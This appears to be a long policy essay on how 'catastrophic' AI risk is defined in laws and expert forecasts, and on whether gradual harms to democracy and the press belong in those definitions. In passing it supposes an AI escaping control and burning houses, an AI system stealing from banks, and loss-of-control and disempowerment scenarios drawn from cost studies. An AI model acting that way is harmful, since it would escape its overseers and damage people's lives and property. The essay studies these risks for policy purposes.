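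The casualty threshold is close to California's, but the money threshold is a hundred times higher. Setting 50 deaths equal to $100 billion implies a value of $2 billion per death, so deaths probably account for most of the 62%. A train crash that killed 50 people would count, but an attack that destroyed $50 billion of property without killing anyone would not.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. California's definition leaves out many such cases. An expert who expected an ordinary accident, such as a fatal leak at a chemical plant, could therefore answer yes to the LEAP question and still think catastrophic risk was low under California's definition.

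Forecasters estimated the probability of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the probability at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the median expert put the probability at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

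The estimate for 2050 falls only from 62% to between 1% and 5% when the threshold rises from 50 people to a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times as many. If each tenfold rise in the threshold cut the estimate by the same proportion, that cut would be 30–45%. The chance of an event with 1,000 deaths, where Britain's "catastrophic" level starts, would then be roughly 30–40%. Nobody asked the panel about 1,000 deaths, and the real decline is unlikely to be so even. But the calculation suggests that moving from California's casualty threshold to Britain's might lower an estimate by only a third to a half.

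The lower threshold applies to an event, while the higher one applies to deaths over a five-year period. A chain of wars and famines might therefore meet the higher threshold even if no single event killed a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters doubted that deaths would ever reach that level, because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act first.

Experts also had to decide when a catastrophe counts as an AI catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Those who gave AI a large share thought it would be involved in almost every route to disaster. Others treated the main dangers from other sources as separate from AI. Requiring AI to have contributed materially, as California does, would exclude some disasters in which AI played only a minor part,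 and would probably lower the larger estimates.

### The chance that democracies turn authoritarian

LEAP asked about institutions separately. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian according to the EIU's index. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert and superforecaster expected the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay about the same through 2040. But assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight would turn authoritarian, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more.

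In the same rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. The panel thought the loss of two large democracies was about five times as likely, even though that forecast covered ten fewer years. A study that counted only mass deaths would leave out the loss of democracies.

Forecasters did not have to attribute the outcome to AI, though, so the 25% is not an estimate of harm caused by AI. Estimating AI's contribution would require subtracting the chance of the same outcome without rapid AI progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute did not give in its summary. The forecasters who expected more authoritarian states did argue that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

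The question also covers only severe damage to democracy. The EIU calls a country authoritarian only if it scores 4 or less out of 10. A country whose government ignored court rulings and intimidated newspapers, but still held contested elections, might score 5 or 6 and not count. The chance that at least one of the eight countries falls to 6 or lower must be at least as high as the chance that two become authoritarian, and is probably much higher.

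### Losses that never form one event

LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime show how much harm a definition based on a single event can miss. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. For 2031, the experts' median forecast was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

The panel also gave figures for 2026 and 2028. Linear interpolation for the missing years gives total losses from 2026 to 2031 of about $310 billion with rapid progress and about $215 billion with slow progress. The difference of roughly $95 billion is a crude estimate of the losses that faster AI progress would add. This is close to the $100 billion threshold in LEAP's question about a major event, but none of it would count there because the losses come from a great many separate crimes.

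### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

The MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does not require harm to come from a single incident, and it counts damage to institutions as well as deaths. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

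For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The researchers described what each level meant for ten kinds of harm. The table shows the two highest levels.

| Kind of harm | "Severe" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
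| Infrastructure | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
| Property damage | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | Economic collapse, $100 billion or more |
| Environment | Widespread ecosystem collapse, extinction of species | Devastation of a continent, or global ecological collapse |
| Toxic or malicious content | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |
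| Discrimination | Systemic oppression, up to conditions like apartheid | Systemic oppression worldwide |
| Human and civil rights | Systematic violations, up to near-total loss of rights | Complete abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe |
| Democratic norms | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | Breaches affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

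MIT FutureTech told experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any of the ten rows. If the same experts had considered only deaths, property and money, and had answered consistently, their estimates would have been the same or lower.

Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies would take no further measures against AI risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Several risks to institutions also ranked high, with 18.0% for the concentration of power and wealth in the hands of those who control AI, about 14% for failures of governance, and 12.8% for false or misleading information. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval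 for false or misleading information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so the estimate could have fallen below 10%, which would have removed that risk from the 18.

The experts also thought the concentration of power would be hard to prevent. They expected practical, cost-effective measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers or states, but only from 18% to 11% for the concentration of power.

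Harm to institutions was even more prominent when the researchers asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns without using the scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth (21.6%). Neither disinformation nor the loss of a shared reality was among the five most severe risks on the scale. The researchers suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns the scale doesn't fully capture, or that risks outside their own field may have come to mind more easily.

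### Matching deaths with damage to democracy

The scale includes harm to democracy, but sets a much higher threshold for it than for financial loss. An authoritarian takeover of one country is only "severe", the same class as a $200 million loss. A $100 billion loss is "catastrophic" even if it all falls on one country. Hurricanes Harvey in 2017 and Ian in 2022 each did more damage than that in the United States. A ten-year decline of a country's courts and press would probably be "substantial" or "severe", and the study's five-year period would cover only half of it.

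However, the rows are inconsistent. A "total surveillance state" seems to require only one country, so an expert could rate an authoritarian takeover of one country as catastrophic for privacy but not for democracy. An expert could also estimate the takeover's economic cost. If democracy eventually raises output by about 20%, as estimated in the previous section, the end of American democracy would cost about $6 trillion a year, far into the catastrophic range.

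The researchers recognised that the levels might not match across types of harm. They suggested that an authoritarian lock-in, which would be very hard to reverse, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the scale understates the risk to democracy, because some lesser democratic harm would be as bad as a million deaths but not count as catastrophic. Someone who thought a lock-in was less bad than a million deaths would conclude that the scale overstates the risk. Measurement cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what people value.

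Another problem is that ordinary losses can reach the money thresholds. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. Under the original threshold, a "catastrophe" from those risks would have been close to certain. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, including the $21 billion that the FBI reported for 2025.

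PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a similar objection from one of the panellists. If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million, even if everybody else benefited. It would be $10 million, enough for the "substantial" level. At the same salary, two million workers would lose $100 billion. An expert would call this catastrophic if they looked only at the number, but not if they also read the words "economic collapse" beside it.

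The experts assigned points to levels of harm rather than kinds, so their answers don't show which reading they used, or how much of the 18% for the concentration of power reflects lost democracy rather than lost income. The researchers note that experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easier to quantify.

The definition of catastrophe affects what governments should conclude from the study. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is clearly right if catastrophe means a million deaths, but much less clear if it means a $100 billion loss, since the United States already faces a higher chance of losing that much from hurricanes alone.

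### Scenarios without a price

A definition can also determine which dangers researchers try to estimate. For their study of loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, most of them about the future of AI. They found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how an outcome would come about and met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They then kept only the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate.

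The graph uses each scenario's dollar cost to represent both how badly people would suffer and how hard the harm would be to stop, so it can't show the difference between an expensive but brief disaster and a cheap but permanent one. The loss of a free press, for example, might well be permanent but have a low dollar cost.

Human disempowerment was left out of scope because it would have needed a price, and no market puts a price on influence over how society is run. To estimate the cost, someone would have to value what people lose if they are alive and perhaps richer than before, but no longer have any of that influence.

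Two arguments about disempowerment are still among the 12 scenarios, because the philosophers who made them, Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith, named extinction as one way it could happen. Stix and colleagues valued both as extinction, at $543.5 trillion, which is the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000, less than 1/280 of the value that the US Transportation Department uses. The study therefore gave no separate value to disempowerment that people survive.

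One scenario with its own cost estimate involves gradual social harm. An AI email assistant makes people more anxious and easily offended, and it takes years for everyone to notice that many have become excessively distrustful. Stix and colleagues assumed that an extra 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, would develop an anxiety disorder, with medical costs of $2,305 each. The resulting estimate of $6.3 billion a year includes treatment but not the loss of trust.

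That is well below the $30 billion that a note on their graph gives as the lowest cost. Their appendix also puts the cost of an AI system stealing from financial institutions at $3 billion, only about twice the threshold for a national-level event, which they took from the US government. The cheapest scenarios are therefore much closer to that threshold than the note suggests.

From 12 scenarios, the study inferred that writers use "loss of control" for disasters above the national threshold. But it had set aside 28 others that met a definition of loss of control, and some of those could involve slow harms whose cost is small at first or impossible to state. The study gives no probabilities, so leaving out disempowerment did not directly lower any estimate of risk. It could lower later estimates if forecasters or officials take the 12 priced scenarios as the list of dangers to assess.

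Stix and colleagues accept that cost may not be the best measure, and that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" with no clear starting point. They mention health or wellbeing as alternatives. A wellbeing measure could in principle include the fear and frustration of living under constant surveillance, though researchers would first have to adapt it to AI scenarios.

### Why the gaps are hard to interpret

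The table sets some of the estimates from LEAP and the MIT study side by side.

| Outcome | By | Assumption about AI | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (LEAP) | 2050 | None | 62% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity (LEAP) | 2030 | Slow or rapid progress | 0.08% or 1% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity (LEAP) | 2050 | Slow or rapid progress | 1% or 5% |
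| Two more large democracies turn authoritarian (LEAP) | 2040 | Rapid progress | About 25% |
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (MIT) | 2030 | No new measures against AI risks | 21.5% |
| Catastrophe from concentration of power (MIT) | 2030 | No new measures against AI risks | 18.0% |

For 2030, the MIT figure for dangerous capabilities is about 20 to 270 times LEAP's figure for the death of a tenth of humanity. The definition surely explains part of this gap, because a million deaths or a $100 billion loss is far more likely than 820 million deaths. The MIT researchers give the same explanation for the low estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths and put the risk at 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

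But the respondents also differed. MIT's experts rated the risks they specialised in, and may have been unusually worried about them. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. By contrast, LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher figure than its experts for the event with 50 deaths, a much less extreme outcome.

Some of the gap between the LEAP and MIT estimates could remain even if both panels held identical views and used the same definition, because LEAP reported the median answer and MIT the mean. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Opinions about catastrophe often divide in this way, and MIT's experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes.

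Small differences in wording can also change whether an event counts. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June, export controls were imposed on two Anthropic models, but they did not count because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released the models.

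### An experiment to isolate the definition

To measure the effect of the definition alone, researchers would need to give everyone on one panel the same deadline and assumptions about AI, but choose at random which definition each person sees. AI Impacts assigned most questions at random in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, and its *FAQ* explains that the people who answered each one were therefore an unbiased sample of all respondents.

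The experiment could test eight versions of the definition by varying three parts: a threshold of 50 or 1,000 deaths, a single incident or a total over five years, and concrete harm alone or concrete harm plus damage to institutions. Institutional damage would need a measure that people could check afterwards, such as a fall of 0.2 in a country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index. Each person would estimate the risk once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress, and the difference would indicate how much of the risk they attributed to faster progress.

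With 272 experts, only 34 would see each version, but every comparison could use all 272 answers. For example, the answers of the 136 experts whose definition included institutions could be compared with those of the other 136. If individual answers typically differed from the average by about 25 percentage points, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about nine points, but would probably miss an effect of three points.

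The researchers should record these answers before anyone sees the group's results, since discussion would mix the definitions together. They could then show each expert the other versions and check whether the expert's estimates are consistent. Adding institutional damage to a definition can't make catastrophe less likely, so anyone who gave the broader version a lower probability would have misunderstood it or changed their mind. Each expert could also divide their estimate among deaths, money and institutions, a breakdown missing from the MIT study.

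## Arguments for and against excluding gradual harms

Most defenders of a narrow definition accept that gradual harm matters. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told TechCrunch in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* that algorithmic discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams were also risks. But he said the law "was never intended to cover the field" and that other bills dealt with those harms. He had given NPR (2024) a similar answer about SB 1047. Most critics of a narrow definition also want rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The two sides mainly disagree about whether slow damage to courts, elections and the press should fall under the same definition, and the same powers, as an attack that kills hundreds of people.

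### Proof and causes

A court can establish how many people died in an explosion and what the buildings were worth. If it had to decide whether a country's press had lost its independence, experts would disagree about what independence means, and a developer could hardly have known the answer in advance. This is a good reason to keep institutional harm out of any rule that fines a company for damage already done.

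The argument is weaker for rules about risk, because nobody can count deaths that haven't happened. A judge deciding whether a new model was likely to kill 60 people would have to weigh experts' forecasts, much as in the case about the press. Courts also predict intangible harm, as when American judges block a merger that may substantially lessen competition. But it took decades of cases to give that phrase a workable meaning, and courts have no such body of cases on AI and the press.

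Causes are also easier to trace when harm is sudden, because an attack leaves server logs and payment records. Vox's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025) points out that even under SB 53, courts would have to decide how to determine fault, and the Binance theft shows how hard that can be. Investigators of a theft can still hope to find the missing evidence, but if institutions decline over ten years, there might never be enough evidence to isolate AI's contribution.

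The law doesn't always have to trace a harm to one source. Regulators can limit how much soot a power station emits without proving that its soot made a particular child ill, because researchers have measured how much illness a given amount of soot causes across a population. Nobody has made a comparable measurement of AI's effect on institutions. Until somebody does, the difficulty of tracing causes is a strong argument against penalties for gradual harm, but also a reason to start collecting the data.

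### Agreement across parties

People who disagree about most political questions agree that mass death is bad. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). In Washington, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over what she called the "greatest risks" (quoted in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Harm to institutions is more divisive. If a model refuses to repeat a false claim that an election was stolen, some voters will see this as protecting elections and others as censorship.

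However, people who agree about the harm have not always supported the same law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its narrow focus. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener recalled that both supporters and opponents had attributed things to the bill that weren't in it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Industry support may also have influenced the Illinois vote, since OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill.

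Some institutional harms are less divisive than others. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, agreed on a definition that mentions civil liberties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban "superintelligence", which their summary defines partly by an ability to overthrow or undermine the US government. Few politicians would openly defend cancelling an election or jailing a judge, so a definition limited to such acts might attract wide support. However, it would cover coups better than the slow decline of institutions. The need for agreement is a good reason to avoid vague terms such as "misinformation", but not to leave out specific violations of a constitution.

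### Keeping the term narrow

Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) limited its proposed duties to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Anthropic chose these risks because it thought the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. A short list helps officials use their time well. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. It can warn hospitals about a nerve agent, but it can't do much about a newspaper that dismisses its court reporter. If it also received every complaint about biased software, its staff might take days to find a report about a nerve agent.

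People who care most about gradual harms may have reason to want a narrow federal definition, because it could protect state laws on those harms. Anthropic's framework would let federal law replace state law only in the areas Congress chose to regulate, such as testing for catastrophic risk. If Congress defined catastrophic risk to include discrimination and damage to democracy, and then overrode state laws on everything the definition covered, states could lose their rules on biased hiring software and election deepfakes.

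Legislators who pass an AI law that excludes gradual harms may feel they have done enough, even if the law was meant as a minimum. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 1047's limits, which applied only to mass casualties or massive economic damage, the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise told reporters in Illinois that transparency, testing and audits were a foundation and not the upper limit.

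The case for a narrow definition is convincing for emergency offices, which have to act quickly on what they receive. It is much less convincing for the plans that developers publish, because developers could add a chapter on manipulation without weakening the chapter on viruses much.

### The power to halt models

Opponents of a broad definition also worry that a government could misuse it. A model that helps reporters search leaked documents for evidence of a minister's corruption will probably reduce trust in the government. The minister could call this harm to institutions and have the model suspended. *Innovation Can't Win*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that countries can apply their own definitions of democracy under an international AI treaty, and that China requires AI-generated media to comply with its policies on speech.

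Recent events in the United States make this worry more credible. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. In August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties" on the company mainly for criticizing the government's views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The matter isn't settled. MeriTalk reported that an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions during a parallel case.

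The June order to Anthropic is another example. It required the company to cut off access to two models for everyone who was not a US national, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models. The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic said it cited only "national security authorities" as its basis (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026)).

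But officials didn't need a law on catastrophic AI risk, broad or narrow, in either case, so a narrow definition doesn't prevent abuse by itself. The safeguards in Anthropic's framework address abuse more directly. For example, an agency might have to sue before it could block a model, act only on listed violations, and treat equally capable models alike. These safeguards would restrain a spiteful official in a country with independent judges, but would do much less where the courts had already lost their independence. A government in such a country would also be the most likely to misuse a power over institutional harm.

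The best argument for excluding gradual harms is that a definition including them could be abused. This argument is nearly decisive against letting ministers halt models for harming institutions. It has little bearing on whether companies should test for manipulation or a statistics office should count reporters, because neither activity gives anyone the power to halt a model.

### What is easy to count

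Critics of numerical thresholds fear that officials may concentrate on deaths and financial losses because they are easy to count, even when the loss of a free press would do a country more harm. American commanders made a similar mistake during the Vietnam War, when they measured progress partly by the number of enemy dead, which was a poor measure of whether they were winning. The experts in the MIT survey named the concentration of power among their greatest concerns almost as often as weapons and cyberattacks.

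Still, someone has to decide when a legal duty begins, and a rule that applies "when the harm matters enough" gives a developer no guidance. The commanders relied too much on one number, but they could have kept counting while paying more attention to other evidence. Similarly, officials can keep a numerical trigger and publish judgements about democracy alongside it, as the Dutch assessors do.

### What developers test for

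Developers are likely to test for the harms a law names and may neglect the others. This was the main fear in a dispute over the EU's Code of Practice in March 2025, when the third draft made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act warned in a letter published by Fortune (2025) that a company with extreme political views could distort elections. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reported a Dutch newspaper's view that companies would no longer have to test their systems for racist or discriminatory content. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a separate letter from civil society organisations published by the digital rights group CDT, objected that the draft had also downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without consent.

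The final Code requires companies to look for risks to rights and society, but lets them decide which ones are systemic. Brando Benifei, a former lead negotiator for the European Parliament, and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed it as a compromise but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

The dispute is evidence of what lawmakers feared, but not of how companies would have acted. Some companies measure harms that no American law on catastrophic risk mentions. Anthropic, for example, studied how often Claude could disempower its users. But this work is voluntary, and companies can stop it at any time. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, and no US law prevented it from doing so.

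Naming a harm in a law helps only if developers can test for it. Researchers can measure whether talking to a model changes people's votes, so there is a strong case for naming manipulation. But testing a model can't show whether publishers will use it to replace reporters, so a developer required to assess that risk would probably just be speculating.

### Damage that is hard to undo

Suppose a country has 2,000 newspaper reporters and loses 15% of them each year as publishers switch to AI. After five years, 887 are left. Publishers that then want to rebuild need experienced reporters to train new ones. If every ten reporters can train one newcomer a year, and 4% of reporters leave in an ordinary year, the total can grow by about 6% a year and would take 14 years to return to 2,000. Nobody would have died during the decline, and no damage threshold would have prompted anyone to act early,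 when the loss was easier to reverse.

Such a process could be starting in New York City's government. At a state senate hearing in January, Odetty Tineo of the union DC 37 said that the city had about 1,500 vacancies for clerks who handle food aid and Medicaid, and that it was in no hurry to fill them because it expected AI to do the work eventually (Gonzalez, *Hearing Report*, 2026). Her union has an interest in more hiring, and tight budgets could also explain the vacancies. But if she is right, the city is losing experienced staff before anyone knows whether AI can replace them.

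Slow decline can sometimes be reversed, though. South Korea built strong courts and a combative press after decades of authoritarian rule. Acting early on weak evidence can also do harm, since a rule that kept AI out of newspapers might bankrupt some that AI could have saved. These points favour early steps that are easy to reverse, such as collecting data or paying for trainee reporters, over bans.

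The narrow list is also hard to defend on grounds of irreversibility, which Anthropic gave as a reason for choosing its four risks. A company can often recover from a $1 billion cyberattack within a year or two. The loss of a generation of reporters or judges is harder to reverse, so by that test alone it belongs on the list more than the cyberattack does.

### Institutions as protection against disaster

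Kasirzadeh and the CNAS primer both argue that weakened institutions make a sudden disaster more likely or more deadly. If so, even someone who cares only about deaths has a reason to care about institutions such as the press. For example, an AI-run attack might contaminate the water supply of a city of one million people, and officials might tell everyone to boil their water. If 90% of residents believed the warning, 100,000 would drink the contaminated water, compared with 400,000 if only 60% believed it.

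Public trust takes years to build. Anthropic uses similar reasoning about physical preparations in its framework, where it asks governments to invest early in measures such as stockpiles and disease surveillance because these also take years to build.

Weak institutions can make disasters worse, but so can poor roads and understaffed hospitals, which are not considered AI catastrophes. A government planning for emergencies should include weak institutions among the things that could lead to deaths. However, that doesn't make each company whose model displaced a few reporters responsible for the deaths in a later attack. The link between institutions and disasters is a much better argument for changing national risk assessments than for changing developers' legal duties.

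### Whose losses count

Damage to rich people's property reaches a dollar threshold more easily than damage to poor people's property. If an AI model escaped control and caused a fire that burned down 1,000 houses worth $1.2 million each, the damage would pass California's $1 billion threshold. A fire that burned down 5,000 houses worth $150,000 each would cause $750 million in damage and fall below the threshold, even though five times as many families would have lost their homes.

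*Testimony* (2026), written evidence to the New York hearing, objected more broadly to a focus on disasters with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the thresholds of the original RAISE Act. It said this focus left out current harms that fall mostly on marginalised and working-class people. At the hearing, Tineo described an AI tool that the city used to choose which families to investigate over their children's welfare. An audit had found that the tool relied on data more than ten years old and on factors that stood in for race and income. Social workers who disagreed with the tool's assessment had no formal way to resolve the conflict.

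Industry witnesses replied that existing discrimination law was adequate, and also that AI needed a national standard. Senator Michelle Hinchey said the two claims could not both be true. They are compatible if the industry thinks current law is good enough but would prefer one set of rules to fifty. Kara Williams of the privacy group EPIC objected more convincingly that people can't use their rights if they don't know that AI made a decision about them. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, added that AI can discriminate without anyone intending it, in ways that some current law permits.

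These arguments justify more law, but not a broader definition of "catastrophic". The written testimony accepted that crisis scenarios needed regulation and supported a separate bill, the New York AI Act, which defines high-risk AI by how people use it. A family investigated because of bad data needs an explanation and an appeal, and a report to an emergency office would provide neither. Many of these harms also injure individuals immediately, so a definition expanded to include the gradual erosion of institutions might still leave them out.

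### The philosophical case

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to the "Catastrophic Conception", their name for the view that the field of AI safety is mainly about disasters from future systems. They propose a "Safety Conception" instead, under which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI. They use conceptual engineering, a method for working out what a term ought to mean given the purposes people have in using it. They want a meaning that explains why research on AI safety belongs together and that helps to reduce harm.

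Their argument about what unites the field is persuasive. Language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text their developers trained them on, so researchers who study one problem can learn about the other. Some proposed catastrophes, such as people permanently losing political power because AI has undermined democracy, are larger versions of harms that misinformation researchers already study.

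Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities to show that their definition would also reduce harm. The first ranks projects by how much harm of any kind each is expected to prevent, the second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third accepts only projects that use engineering methods. They argue that either restriction would lead a community to neglect useful projects and leave some experts out of policy debates. A focus on catastrophes could also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. To critics who might worry that the first community would neglect catastrophes, Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would still put work on catastrophes first whenever that work prevented the most harm, though they suspect that other work would often prevent more.

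This comparison assumes most of its conclusion. If a community already ranks projects by the harm they prevent, restricting its choices can't improve them. But companies have other motives. A company might prefer reducing offensive answers to preventing the use of biological weapons, because customers notice offensive answers every day. Reserving some money for catastrophes could then do more good than leaving the choice open, just as some people save more in a pension they can't touch.

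Vague boundaries are also a bigger problem for a law that imposes fines than for a research field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the Safety Conception's language of harm reduction, and that safety research largely assumes people can measure whether a harm has occurred. A court that became faster but less accountable might leave no litigant measurably worse off, so even a law that covered every harm from AI might not cover the loss of accountability.

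### Four remedies

Options for lawmakers who accept some of the arguments on each side include adopting one broad definition, as the EU has largely done, or keeping a narrow legal trigger and monitoring slow harms separately. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, takes a version of the second approach. It pairs a framework on catastrophic risk with proposals to prepare society for AI's wider effects.

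Another option is to act on early-warning indicators before damage accumulates. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs such as job losses, lawsuits and the spread of fake content, so that slowly growing harms don't go unnoticed. California moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable safety incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

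Finally, lawmakers could leave gradual harms to election, competition and labour law.

| Remedy | What it catches | Who could enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad definition | Sudden and gradual harm, including harm to institutions | An AI regulator | Vague duties, and political misuse if it includes a power to halt models |
| Narrow trigger with separate monitoring | Sudden disasters; slow harms only as published findings | An emergency office for disasters; nobody for slow harms, unless the law requires a response | The government ignores the findings or stops paying for them |
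| Early-warning indicators | Trends in anything officials chose to measure | A regulator or statistics office that can start a review | False alarms, manipulated figures and changes nobody thought to measure |
| Other bodies of law | Particular acts, such as a merger or an unlawful campaign | Existing authorities, courts and private plaintiffs | Each authority sees only part of the decline |

### A five-year decline in the press

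The country with 2,000 newspaper reporters can serve as a test case. In the first year, AI search tools start answering readers' questions directly, and newspaper websites lose a third of their visitors. Publishers replace reporters with AI, and in the third year one company buys 40% of the regional papers. In the fourth year, ministries use a model to score each paper's coverage and move government advertising to friendly papers. By the fifth year, editors avoid stories about ministers.

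One broad definition would probably cover this decline by the fourth or fifth year, when the loss of independence was clear. But the regulator would have to decide whether to act against the search company, the publishers, the developer of the scoring model or the ministries. The ministries are the most to blame, but the regulator probably belongs to the same government. It might find a foreign search company easier to fine, but fining it would leave the advertising scheme in place.

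If the law combined a narrow trigger with separate monitoring, the trigger would never apply, because nobody dies and lost advertising income is not property damage. The monitoring body would report the fall in visitors in the first year and the loss of reporters soon afterwards. The opposition and the remaining journalists could use those reports, but nobody would have to act on them unless the law required, for example, that a minister answer each one in parliament within 90 days. A hostile government could also cut the body's budget in the fourth year.

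An early-warning indicator could prompt action sooner. If the law required a review whenever the number of reporters fell by 20% within two years, the review would begin in the second year, after a fall of 28%. A recession could also cause such a fall, so the consequence should be an inquiry and not a penalty. Publishers might also call people who check AI-written articles reporters, which would hide some of the fall. The indicator would not detect the advertising scheme unless someone also tracked government advertising.

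Other bodies of law are most effective against particular steps in the decline. A competition authority could block the purchase of the regional papers. In the EU, the European Media Freedom Act requires governments to award state advertising by transparent and non-discriminatory criteria, so a newspaper that lost its share could complain. Labour law might require publishers to consult unions before dismissing reporters. In New York, the Communications Workers of America told the hearing that it supported a Fair News Act, which would extend AI protections to journalists and news readers. Election law would help little, because most of the decline takes place outside campaigns. No single authority would be responsible for the decline as a whole, and none could order editors to publish stories they were afraid to run.

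Connecting an indicator to an authority that can already act would probably work best. The fall in the number of reporters would then bring in the competition authority in the second year, a year before the purchase it could block. This would not restore the readers lost to AI search, but the papers would still have several owners when ministers began to move their advertising. The authority would also need to be independent, so before the decline began, lawmakers would have to make it hard for ministers to dismiss its head.
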